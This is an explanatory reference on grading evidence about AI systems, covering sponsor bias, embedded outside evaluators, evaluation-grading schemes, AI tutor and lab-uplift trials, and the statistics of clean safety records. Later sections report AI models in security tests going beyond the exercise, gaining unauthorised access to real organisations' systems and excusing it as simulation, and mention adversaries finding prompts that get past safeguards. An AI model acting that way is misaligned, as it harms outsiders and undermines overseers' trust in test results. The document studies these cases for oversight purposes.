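### Should funding itself lower a rating?

In 2013 the Cochrane Library published two editorials on whether Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool should have an item for funding. Lisa Bero, later a co-author of the 2017 review, argued that it should. Sponsored drug studies favoured the sponsor's product even when they scored as well as independent studies on the existing items, so she reasoned that the tool was missing some bias that a funding item could catch.

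Jonathan Sterne, who went on to help develop RoB 2, argued against adding a funding item to Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool. Funding is a reason why a study might be biased, whereas the tool's items cover how bias enters a study. If a sponsor's influence led to selective reporting, reviewers should record selective reporting. If it led to a weak comparison, the trial may accurately answer an unhelpful question. If unfavourable trials were never published, assessing the published ones can't reveal the missing results. A funding item would also penalise well-run trials for who paid for them, and would penalise badly run ones twice, once for their flaws and once for their funding.

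RoB 2 has no funding item, so Sterne's view prevailed there. But in its handbook, Cochrane asks reviewers to consider whether a trial's conflicts of interest are cause for notable concern, and to take the answer into account in their other judgements. The Education Endowment Foundation's Toolkit is closer to Bero's position, since it removes padlocks for a lack of independent evaluation.

Core GRADE deals with sponsorship under publication bias. Reviewers rate the evidence down if they know of unpublished studies large enough to change the result. Otherwise, they treat small studies funded mostly by industry as a warning sign. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of a review of flavonoids, a group of plant compounds, for haemorrhoids. It found large reductions in bleeding and pain across 11 industry-sponsored trials, each with between 40 and 234 participants. Reviewers record publication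 bias as either "undetected" or "strongly suspected", and only the latter lowers the rating.

This rule would miss a lot of publication bias in AI research. A developer could run six small pilots of a tutor, pick the version and year group that did best, and then pay for one trial with 5,000 pupils. Reviewers who didn't know about the pilots would record publication bias as undetected. They might still be right to trust the large trial, since it would have tested the chosen version on new pupils, but it would provide no evidence about the year groups the company had dropped.

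A funding item would be more useful when reviewers can see little else about a study. If they have a dated protocol, the raw data and a register of all the trials, they can look for each kind of influence directly, and the sponsor's name adds little. Most AI studies come with few of these, so Bero's argument is stronger for them than it was for drugs. Reviewers have good reason to record who paid for the study, who designed the test and who held the data, even if none of this automatically lowers the rating.

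### Who tests AI systems before release

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers usually assess the risks of their most capable models by having internal teams test the model's capabilities and then its safeguards. Outside assessors can check how this was done or apply their own methods, and developers involve them when and as deeply as they think will be most informative. The developer therefore controls access to the system as well as most of the testing. A drug company has less control, because once a drug is on sale, a university can buy it and run a trial without asking the company.

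Developers also choose how to word their findings. In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version read by METR put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that calling it roughly two would have told readers more than calling it less than two.

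The public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, which readers of the public version could not have worked out.

Selective publication happens with benchmarks too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and co-authors, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. It found that the site let some developers publish only the scores they wanted, and that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and chance alone moved each score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. Several co-authors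 worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, and the site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

### Rules for outside evaluators

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on the terms for such work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and receive pay that does not depend on what they find. It also asks companies to bring in more than one evaluating organisation and let them disclose where they disagree. Evaluators would have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering result.

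The letter allows companies to redact findings, but only through a time-limited process and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Its signatories describe the list as incomplete and want the conditions codified and enforced. They cite AEF-1, the Forum's standard for third-party evaluations, as one existing set of terms. According to METR (2025), METR staff had helped write that standard.

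AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, compares it with the conflict-of-interest policies of scientific journals and medical societies and concludes that it has gaps those policies closed long ago. An earlier post had criticised the Forum's ties to the AI industry, and people involved in the project cited AEF-1 in reply as their guidelines on independence.

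One gap in the checklist is that it covers only current employment. It asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so somebody who left the company last month, or who has an offer to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In one of the cases Bak-Coleman gives, an evaluator worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic while in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist answer for simultaneous employment was still "No".

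Section 2.4 of AEF-1 partly answers this criticism. It requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", which covers a pending job offer. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks comes from METR's own disclosure section, so METR reported them without a specific prompt. Other evaluators may be less forthcoming, and people who fill in a checklist tend to answer the questions on it. Adding a question about the past four years would be a small burden, since a rule like that of *PNAS* requires disclosure and doesn't exclude anybody.

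Section 2.2 requires that the company under evaluation did not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", but it does not limit control by the company's rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an interpretability company, in April 2025, and Goodfire became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it. The announcements do not indicate that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart specialists follow a stricter rule when they write guidelines. A panel member with ties to a maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote.

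Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues, that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it can't deal with the influence of future access. The influence of future access is probably the hardest problem to fix. An evaluator whose work depends on a company's invitation has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, whether or not the company pays them, and disclosure doesn't remove that incentive. A legal right of access would remove it, and a rule that a company can't end an evaluator's access without publishing its reasons might too.

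In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. A fixed fee would satisfy the open letter's rule against payments that depend on the findings. But Anthropic and Accenture announced a large commercial partnership in December 2025, and if it is still running, Accenture would fail the letter's rule against other significant business with the developer.

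### METR's placement at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six staff had company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) noted that METR publishes its own conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them.

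Anthropic can remove information from what METR publishes. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that some relevant information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to let evaluators see this material and report their reasoned conclusions. It adds that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

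On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff between August and October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free model tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

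Anthropic used its right to redact on most of the key evidence, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, which is more than readers of antidepressant trials knew. But METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

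Earlier reviews were done under formally weaker terms, but less was cut from them. METR (2026) examined five redactions in March, each with a stated reason. It had minor objections to two of the labels and judged that none of the five passages would have added much to the public's understanding of the risk. Anthropic could have vetoed a review that was published on 20 October but agreed before the new arrangement. It didn't, and it made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who worked only from the company's internal risk report. Evaluators who see more confidential material have more to leave out, so deeper access doesn't automatically give the public more evidence.

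A right to redact any non-public information is also broader than the open letter recommends. The open letter lists protecting trade secrets as an acceptable reason for redaction, but an outsider can't judge whether each November redaction protected a critical interest. The British Parliament's committee on business, innovation, science and trade tried to find out, but on 4 December Anthropic declined to give it the unredacted report or the omitted information, even though the committee is not a rival developer. White (2026) accepts in the company's letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

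Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. METR also relies on companies for access and tokens, and it lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments.

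Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies should publish their evidence even if their evaluators are perfectly independent. An auditor normally checks a company's claims against agreed standards, but the study of how humans might lose control of AI has no settled methods on which to base such standards. Researchers develop methods by arguing over evidence that all of them can see. If companies show their evidence only to chosen evaluators and publish only the verdicts, other researchers can't find the mistakes, and the standards will take longer to develop. Reviewers who grade the evidence also can't assess risk of bias or indirectness in evidence they haven't seen, so they have to treat the verdict as expert opinion.

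### Whether companies act on the findings

Even an independent and well-informed evaluator may change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looked for public evidence of what happened after 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings in these reports and classed 211 as adverse results that might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk.

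For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response on the public record. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company had to attribute it publicly to the finding. A company that read a report and fixed the problem without mentioning it would be counted as not responding, so 86% is closer to an upper limit on how often companies failed to act than an estimate of it. Governments also rarely responded. The researchers documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

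The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and following them up, like those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Stephen Casper, one of its authors, also signed the open letter on embedded evaluators, so he had already publicly supported stronger outside oversight. The numbers still show a gap in the record. If companies do fix most of what evaluators find, they could easily show it by publishing a short reply to each report.

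### What developers can do that outsiders cannot

Some studies would not exist if developers didn't run them. A developer can test a model months before release, switch off its safeguards to see what it would do without them, and search its training data for the answers to a benchmark. It can randomly give a new feature to some users and not others, on a scale no university could match. It can also pay for field trials, as Google DeepMind did for its AI tutor. The engineers who built the model often know best which settings make it fail, and an outside team with two weeks and limited access may miss a capability that those engineers would have found in an afternoon.

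By the time a university has won a grant and run a trial, the vendor has usually replaced the model. If reviewers excluded every developer's study, they would often have no evidence on the current model.

Developers' studies don't always favour their products. In January 2026 Anthropic published a randomised trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one, and didn't finish significantly faster. The trial was small and measured learning over a single session. But Anthropic sells a coding assistant and had no commercial reason to produce this result, so its funding is no reason to doubt it.

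A favourable result needs more support, and the developer can supply much of it without revealing how it trained the model. It can register a protocol before data collection begins, let an outside team write and mark the test, and give that team the right to publish whatever it finds. If the developer has done none of this, readers have little to judge the result by except who paid for it. A developer that has done all of it could fairly object to having its result discounted on that basis.

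## Grading claims about AI: existing schemes and two worked examples

Several organisations already publish grades for AI. Some grade a system or the company that makes it, while others grade the evidence behind a claim, as GRADE does. A system's grade can differ from the grade of the evidence about it. For example, there may be solid evidence that a chatbot behaves badly, or a chatbot may earn a top mark on a test that bears little resemblance to real use.

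### Grades for systems and companies

AILuminate is a chatbot safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit whose members include many AI companies. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how testers send a chatbot prompts written to draw out harmful answers in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and unsound medical advice. A set of language models classifies every answer as acceptable or not, and people check a small share of these judgements. The chatbot gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each hazard. Grades below Excellent are relative to a reference system built from existing models. "Very Good", for instance, means the chatbot gave fewer than half as many unacceptable answers as the reference system.

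Every test is one prompt and one answer, so a chatbot that refuses the first request but complies with the tenth could still be graded Excellent. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety. Several of them work for companies that build chatbots, including Google and Meta, so some of the companies whose chatbots are tested also helped to write the test.

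The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathers public documents and survey answers on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read the material and give each company a letter grade in the areas they know. The institute averages the experts' grades within each area, then averages the area grades to get an overall grade. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic ranked first of nine companies with a C+ and Mistral ranked last with an F.

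The overall grade hides large differences between categories. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for its preparations against extreme risks. Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't reconstruct how a company got its grade. On some indicators, companies get credit just for disclosing information, including for answering the institute's survey. The institute also has to assume that official company reports are truthful.

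One of the index's indicators is whether a company runs controlled trials of how much AI helps people cause harm. Rewarding such trials is reasonable, but the index does not rate how credible their results are.

### Grades for evidence

Evaluation Cards, a public website, collects reported benchmark scores for thousands of models. For each model, it shows whether the published details are enough for someone to repeat the tests, which areas of risk have results, who ran the tests, and whether the scores can fairly be compared with another model's. Only about 3% of the scores have complete documentation of the test setup. On one flagship model's page, 31% of the results came from the developer and 69% from outsiders.

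The site doesn't rank models, fill in missing results, or establish whether a benchmark measures what people think it measures. Even a GPQA score that an outside team documented perfectly would be weak evidence of general reasoning ability.

Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, combine a grade for the system with a grade for the evidence. They rate one released version of an AI agent on 40 capabilities, such as whether a run has a fixed limit, from 0 to 3. Separately, they record how they know. The weakest evidence is documentation, followed by code, the developer's own test runs, a published test suite that anyone can rerun, and tests by the assessor or by an independent third party. Each kind of evidence has a credit between 0 and 1, and the score for a capability is

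score = (rating / 3) × credit

A strong safeguard (3) that appears only in the documentation, with a credit of 0.5, scores 0.5. An adequate safeguard (2) that the assessors found in the code, with a credit of 0.7, scores 0.47. The scores are almost equal, although nobody has checked that the first safeguard exists. Naik and colleagues chose the credits by judgement and have not calibrated them. They do reduce this problem by setting minimum requirements. Without evidence from actual runs, an agent can earn at most two of the seven "stripes". They tried the scheme on 30 public agents, using only code and documentation. Seventeen earned one stripe, one earned two, and the other 12 got no definite level because the language models used as judges had not seen the necessary files.

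Computer scientists have also tried GRADE itself. Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, reviewed 2,289 studies of routing, in which software chooses which model, or which part of a model, handles an input. No standard tool existed for judging bias in such studies, so they wrote one and used it to rate 38% of the comparisons at high risk of bias. They then applied GRADE's five domains and gave a rating of low or very low certainty to every claim that one family of methods beats another.

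Mai and colleagues' adaptation has two weak points. The tool's overall judgement doesn't depend on whether a study reported repeated runs or any other measure of chance variation, so a study based on a single run can still be rated low-risk. Only a quarter of the studies reported such a measure. It is also unclear where ratings start. The methods section starts comparative claims at low, but the caption of the results table starts all ratings at high. The best-supported comparison has two serious concerns, so it would end at very low under the first rule and at low under the second, which is the rating they report.

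GRADE's rule doesn't settle what starting rating benchmark comparisons should get. Both methods answer the same questions, which is a closer match than random assignment provides. But the researchers decide how carefully to tune each method, and they usually want one to win.

No published test appears to show that people make better decisions with any of these five schemes than without them. The schemes' makers have mostly tested consistency. When Naik and colleagues had their judges rate the same evidence again, 27 of 30 agents got the same level, but when the judges saw a different set of files, only 11 of 22 did. In a pilot of the routing tool, agreement between two independent assessments on the overall rating was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because a consistent scheme can still be wrong, a more useful experiment would give two groups of buyers the same vendors' claims,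 one group with grades and one without, and compare their predictions with the results of later trials.

Even GRADE has a mixed record of predicting whether an estimate will hold steady as new studies arrive. Gerald Gartlehner and co-authors (2015) tested this and found its predictive validity low. A rating is therefore useful mainly because the rater has to give reasons, which readers can dispute.

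### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials from 2026 bear on the claim that AI tutoring raises attainment, and their results point in different directions.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly assigned half of the mathematics classes in each school and grade to use the tutoring mode of Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned those lessons around the tool, and pupils shared a device in pairs. The other classes had ordinary lessons. Google led the research, with support from its philanthropic arm and the Gates Foundation. Fab AI, a partner organisation that works on technology for disadvantaged learners, led the evaluation. An outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had the tutor.

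Pupils in the tutor classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488. Google and Fab AI equate this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. This estimate is so high because it assumes that pupils in low- and middle-income countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. In its announcement, *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning*, Google presented this trial and another study as demonstrating "the positive profound effect AI can have on learning".

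The results in the appendix to the trial report are less encouraging. The tutor classes had started 0.17 standard deviations behind, so the researchers were right to adjust for earlier scores, but without that adjustment the gain is 0.216 and its interval includes zero. The effect was about 0.35 in grade 8 but slightly negative (−0.08) in grade 7, which made up a third of the classes.

The trial lost few pupils. Of those tested at the start, 93.3% of the tutor group and 90.7% of the control group also took the final test. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where researchers record their plans and outcomes, has "No" as the answer to whether losses were related to treatment. This is wrong, because the researchers' own analysis found a statistically significant difference in losses between the groups. The difference is small enough to pass the What Works Clearinghouse's stricter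 limit, so it probably did little harm to the results.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor built into the practice website Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. In each school they randomly chose one or two of the three grades, where pupils who were behind in mathematics used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial sessions. Pupils in the other grades who were behind had the usual sessions. Two Canadian research councils, a private foundation and a research network funded the work. Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that the organization supplied data and advice on its platform but did not design or run the trial.

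Pupils assigned to the programme gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Khan prefers a secondary estimate of 0.14, the implied effect of a full year of active participation. A school district should expect the smaller gain, because some pupils leave the sessions during the year.

The AI may have contributed little even to that gain. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The gain for each hour of practice was close to what earlier research found for Khan Academy without the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that "nothing in the achievement data requires the AI tutor to explain it." Low use is common elsewhere too. In two trials of an AI reading platform, *Access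 is Not Enough* (2026) found that nearly half of the pupils left to use it on their own never did, even though they had time set aside for it.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) reports a study with 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Students may have relied on the tutor and learned less, which would be a harm. But final grades can also reflect coursework and instructors' marking habits, so they measure learning less directly than an independent test would.

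In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for a test with or without an AI tutor. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, so age alone can't explain why Liu and co-authors found a loss.

### Rating the claim about tutors

The simple average of the three results, taking 0.07 for Tennessee, is (0.26 + 0.07 − 0.37) / 3, or about −0.01. A reader would conclude that AI tutors make no difference, which none of the three trials found. Weighting by precision would change the average but would not solve the problem, because the trials differ in product, student age, amount of use, comparison and outcome. Three results are too few to show which of these differences matter. Combining unlike studies was also one of the faults in the retracted meta-analysis of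 ChatGPT.

The school trials are similar enough to consider together, but not to average. One question they fit is whether using an AI tutor in timetabled mathematics sessions for at least eight weeks raises lower secondary pupils' scores on an independent test, compared with the mathematics teaching they would otherwise have had. The threshold is zero, so any gain counts.

The ratings in this table and the next are this reference's own and illustrate the method. No guideline panel has reviewed them, and a real review would start with a systematic search. For example, Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describe two further trials with gains from AI in mathematics tutoring by live chat. In one of them, human tutors reviewed the AI's replies.

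**Does an AI tutor in mathematics sessions raise scores? (illustrative rating)**

| Domain | Judgement | Reason | Could a careful rater differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | Both studies are randomised trials. | No |
| Risk of bias | No change | Both used independent tests and lost similar shares of pupils from each group. | Yes. Pupils and teachers knew who had the tutor. The Sierra Leone result depends on adjusting for a gap at the start, and the Tennessee researchers excluded a school where staff had moved pupils between grades. |
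| Inconsistency | No change | Both gains are above zero, and the Tennessee gain lies inside the Sierra Leone interval. | Yes. Grade 7 pupils in Sierra Leone did slightly worse with the tutor. |
| Indirectness | Down one level | Google has replaced the Gemini models, and Khan Academy has redesigned Khanmigo. In Sierra Leone, a support worker at each school kept the devices running. | Yes. A rater who expects newer tutors to teach at least as well might not rate down. |
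| Imprecision | No change | The Sierra Leone interval excludes zero, and the Tennessee trial is larger. | Yes. The lower end of the Sierra Leone interval is only 0.03. |
| Publication bias | Undetected | Both teams registered their trials. | Yes. A full search might find registered trials with no published results. |
| **Overall** | **Moderate** | An AI tutor in mathematics sessions likely raises scores, at least slightly. | Yes. Any one of the stricter judgements would make it low. |

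The imprecision judgement is less clear-cut than the number of pupils suggests. The Sierra Leone analysis included 1,423 pupils, but the researchers assigned whole classes, and pupils in the same class tend to get similar results. The standard error was 0.115, which a trial that assigned pupils individually would reach with about 150 in each group, since √(2/150) is about 0.115. Core GRADE's rule of thumb for outcomes like this is 400 per group.

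Small changes to the question lower the rating. A school might want a gain of at least 0.1 standard deviations before giving up lesson time. The Tennessee estimate is below that threshold and the Sierra Leone estimate is above it, but with an interval that includes it, so the certainty drops to low. Certainty that the AI itself helps is low at best, because neither trial compared the programme with the same lessons, devices and exercises without the AI. In Tennessee, control pupils at 14 of the 18 schools used other mathematics software, but their programme also differed in other ways.

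Leaving out the university trial also needs justification, because anyone can remove an unwelcome result by narrowing the question after seeing it. With all three trials included, raters would lower the rating by at least one more level for inconsistency. More seriously, the average effect would no longer favour the unqualified claim that AI tutoring raises attainment.

### Rating the claim that AI does not help novices in the laboratory

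A developer might argue that a model is safe to release because AI does not help novices with laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the relevant trial. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with help from AI models or with only the internet. They had registered their plan in advance, and the main outcome was performance on a core set of tasks in a real laboratory.

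In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core set, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.76). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four. The result therefore does not show that AI hindered people, but it does not show that AI had no effect either, because many nonzero effects could also have produced it.

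The percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people finishing with AI and 5 of 76 without it. A standard calculation from those counts gives a difference of −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +7. In relative terms, people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish, with an interval from 0.22 to 2.8. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or nearly tripling it.

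The trial was too small to rule out an effect large enough to matter. If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With 77 in each group, researchers would miss it about seven times in ten.

Hong and co-authors also combined the results of the individual tasks, which gave them more data than the few people who finished every task. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, and the interval includes 1 (no effect), but the estimate suggests some help from AI, which the non-significant main result alone does not show.

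Rating the developer's claim requires a threshold for how much help would be important. The table uses an increase of 5 percentage points in the share of people who finish, a threshold chosen for this example. The question is then whether the AI models of late 2026 raise that share by less than 5 points among people without laboratory training, compared with the internet alone.

**Do current AI models make little or no difference to novices in the laboratory? (illustrative rating)**

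| Domain | Judgement | Reason | Could a careful rater differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | The study is a randomised trial. | No |
| Risk of bias | No change | The researchers registered their plan, and success in the laboratory is hard to imagine into being. | Yes. Participants knew whether they had AI, which could have affected their effort. |
| Inconsistency | No change | There is only one trial. | No |
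| Indirectness | Down two levels | The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. | Yes. A rater might take off one level if hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't supply, is what holds novices back. |
| Imprecision | Down two levels | Only nine people finished, and the interval runs from 10 points fewer to 7 points more. | Yes. A rater might take off one level, because only the upper end bears on the claim. |
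| Publication bias | Undetected | Nothing points to a withheld trial. | Yes. Developers run similar studies and choose what to publish. |
| **Overall** | **Very low** | It is very uncertain whether current models make little or no difference. | Yes. The two more lenient judgements together would make it low. |

For the models that Hong and co-authors tested, indirectness would not lower the rating. We would conclude, with low certainty, that AI models of mid-2025 may have made little or no difference. The rating drops from low to very low entirely because of the models' age. People have also had more practice with AI since then, which could make the same model more useful to them.

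The trial's age weakens this result more than it would weaken a finding that AI helped, because later models usually keep the abilities of earlier ones. GRADE's rules don't distinguish between the two cases, so raters have to explain which way they expect the effect to have changed. In the laboratory, AI probably helps more now than it did in the trial, and that is the direction that would make the developer's claim false.

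The same trial would be poor support for the opposite claim, that AI gives novices substantial help. Its interval includes both a large reduction and a large increase in success, so a newspaper that reported the factor of 1.4 as established would be making the same mistake as the developer, in the opposite direction.

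## Evidence that a system is safe

The laboratory trial could not show that AI makes little difference to novices, and claims of safety are often hard to establish for the same reason. One well-documented failure is enough to show that a system can cause a harm, but passing any number of tests does not rule that harm out.

### Showing that a harm can occur

Evidence of harm can be strong even without a control group, as in the study of 97,000 colonoscopies that Guyatt and colleagues cite. Few AI harms can be shown as convincingly without a control group, but harm that an AI agent does by its own actions comes closer.

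In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A control group would add no information, because these actions would not have happened without the model.

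Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. That rate comes from one hacking exercise with the safeguards off, so it is poor evidence of how often a released product would do the same. But a single such run would have refuted a claim that the model never acts against outsiders.

A developer could object that the model thought everything was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often did reason this way, but that its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.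 Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any failure, because most safety tests are simulations.

### What a clean record rules out

Now suppose that a model passes every test. Let p be the chance that it fails in a single use. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

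(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Under the statistical rule of three, if a model passes n independent tests that represent real use, with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A model that passes 3,000 such tests could therefore still fail in 0.1% of uses. Over 100 million uses, which a popular assistant might reach within days, that rate would mean 100,000 failures. The true number may well be zero, but the tests can't rule out 100,000. To lower the bound to ten failures in 100 million uses, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure.

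Even if none of the 97,000 patients in the colonoscopy study had suffered a perforated bowel, the upper bound on the perforation rate would still have been about 1 in 32,000, or roughly 300 in every 10 million procedures.

### Where the rule of three breaks down

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, that they are a random sample of real use, that the failure rate stays the same, and that the testers notice every failure. Colonoscopy comes fairly close to meeting these assumptions, because next year's patients will resemble last year's, hospital records catch most serious bleeding, and nobody is deliberately trying to cause perforations. Tests of AI systems can violate all four assumptions.

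Test prompts are often variations on a few themes. Suppose the 3,000 tests consist of 30 scenarios, each reworded 100 times. If the model treats all the wordings of a scenario alike, only 30 of the tests are independent, and the upper bound is about 10%.

Random tests can miss rare situations in which a model often fails. If 1 use in 10,000 puts the model in a situation where it fails half the time, it will fail about 5,000 times in 100 million uses, but 3,000 randomly chosen tests would have a 74% chance of missing the situation entirely. The rule still holds, because the overall failure rate of 0.005% is below the 0.1% bound. It stops holding when testers write the prompts themselves and never think of the situation, because their tests then put no limit on how often the model fails in it.

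Adversarial users search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. If one prompt in a million works, ordinary testing will almost never find it, but an attacker who tries a million different prompts has a 63% chance of finding at least one. The attacker can then share it with others, for whom the safeguards will fail nearly every time. Running more ordinary tests does little to address this, so developers need a red team that searches at least as hard as a real attacker would.

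The failure rate can also change after the tests, when customers give an agent longer tasks or connect it to their email, or when the vendor replaces the model.

Finally, testers miss some failures. If they notice only a share s of them, the upper bound becomes 3 / (s × n), so missing half of the failures doubles the bound. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, which it had found by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering records for METR.

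Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged. The scan found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. That is much better evidence than the first search, but its strength still depends on what share of incidents the scan would catch. A scan that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because Anthropic already knew what those four incidents looked like. All four also shared a cause, a configuration error that connected tests built by one outside partner to the internet. A sample can easily miss failures that cluster like this.

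### Models that recognise tests

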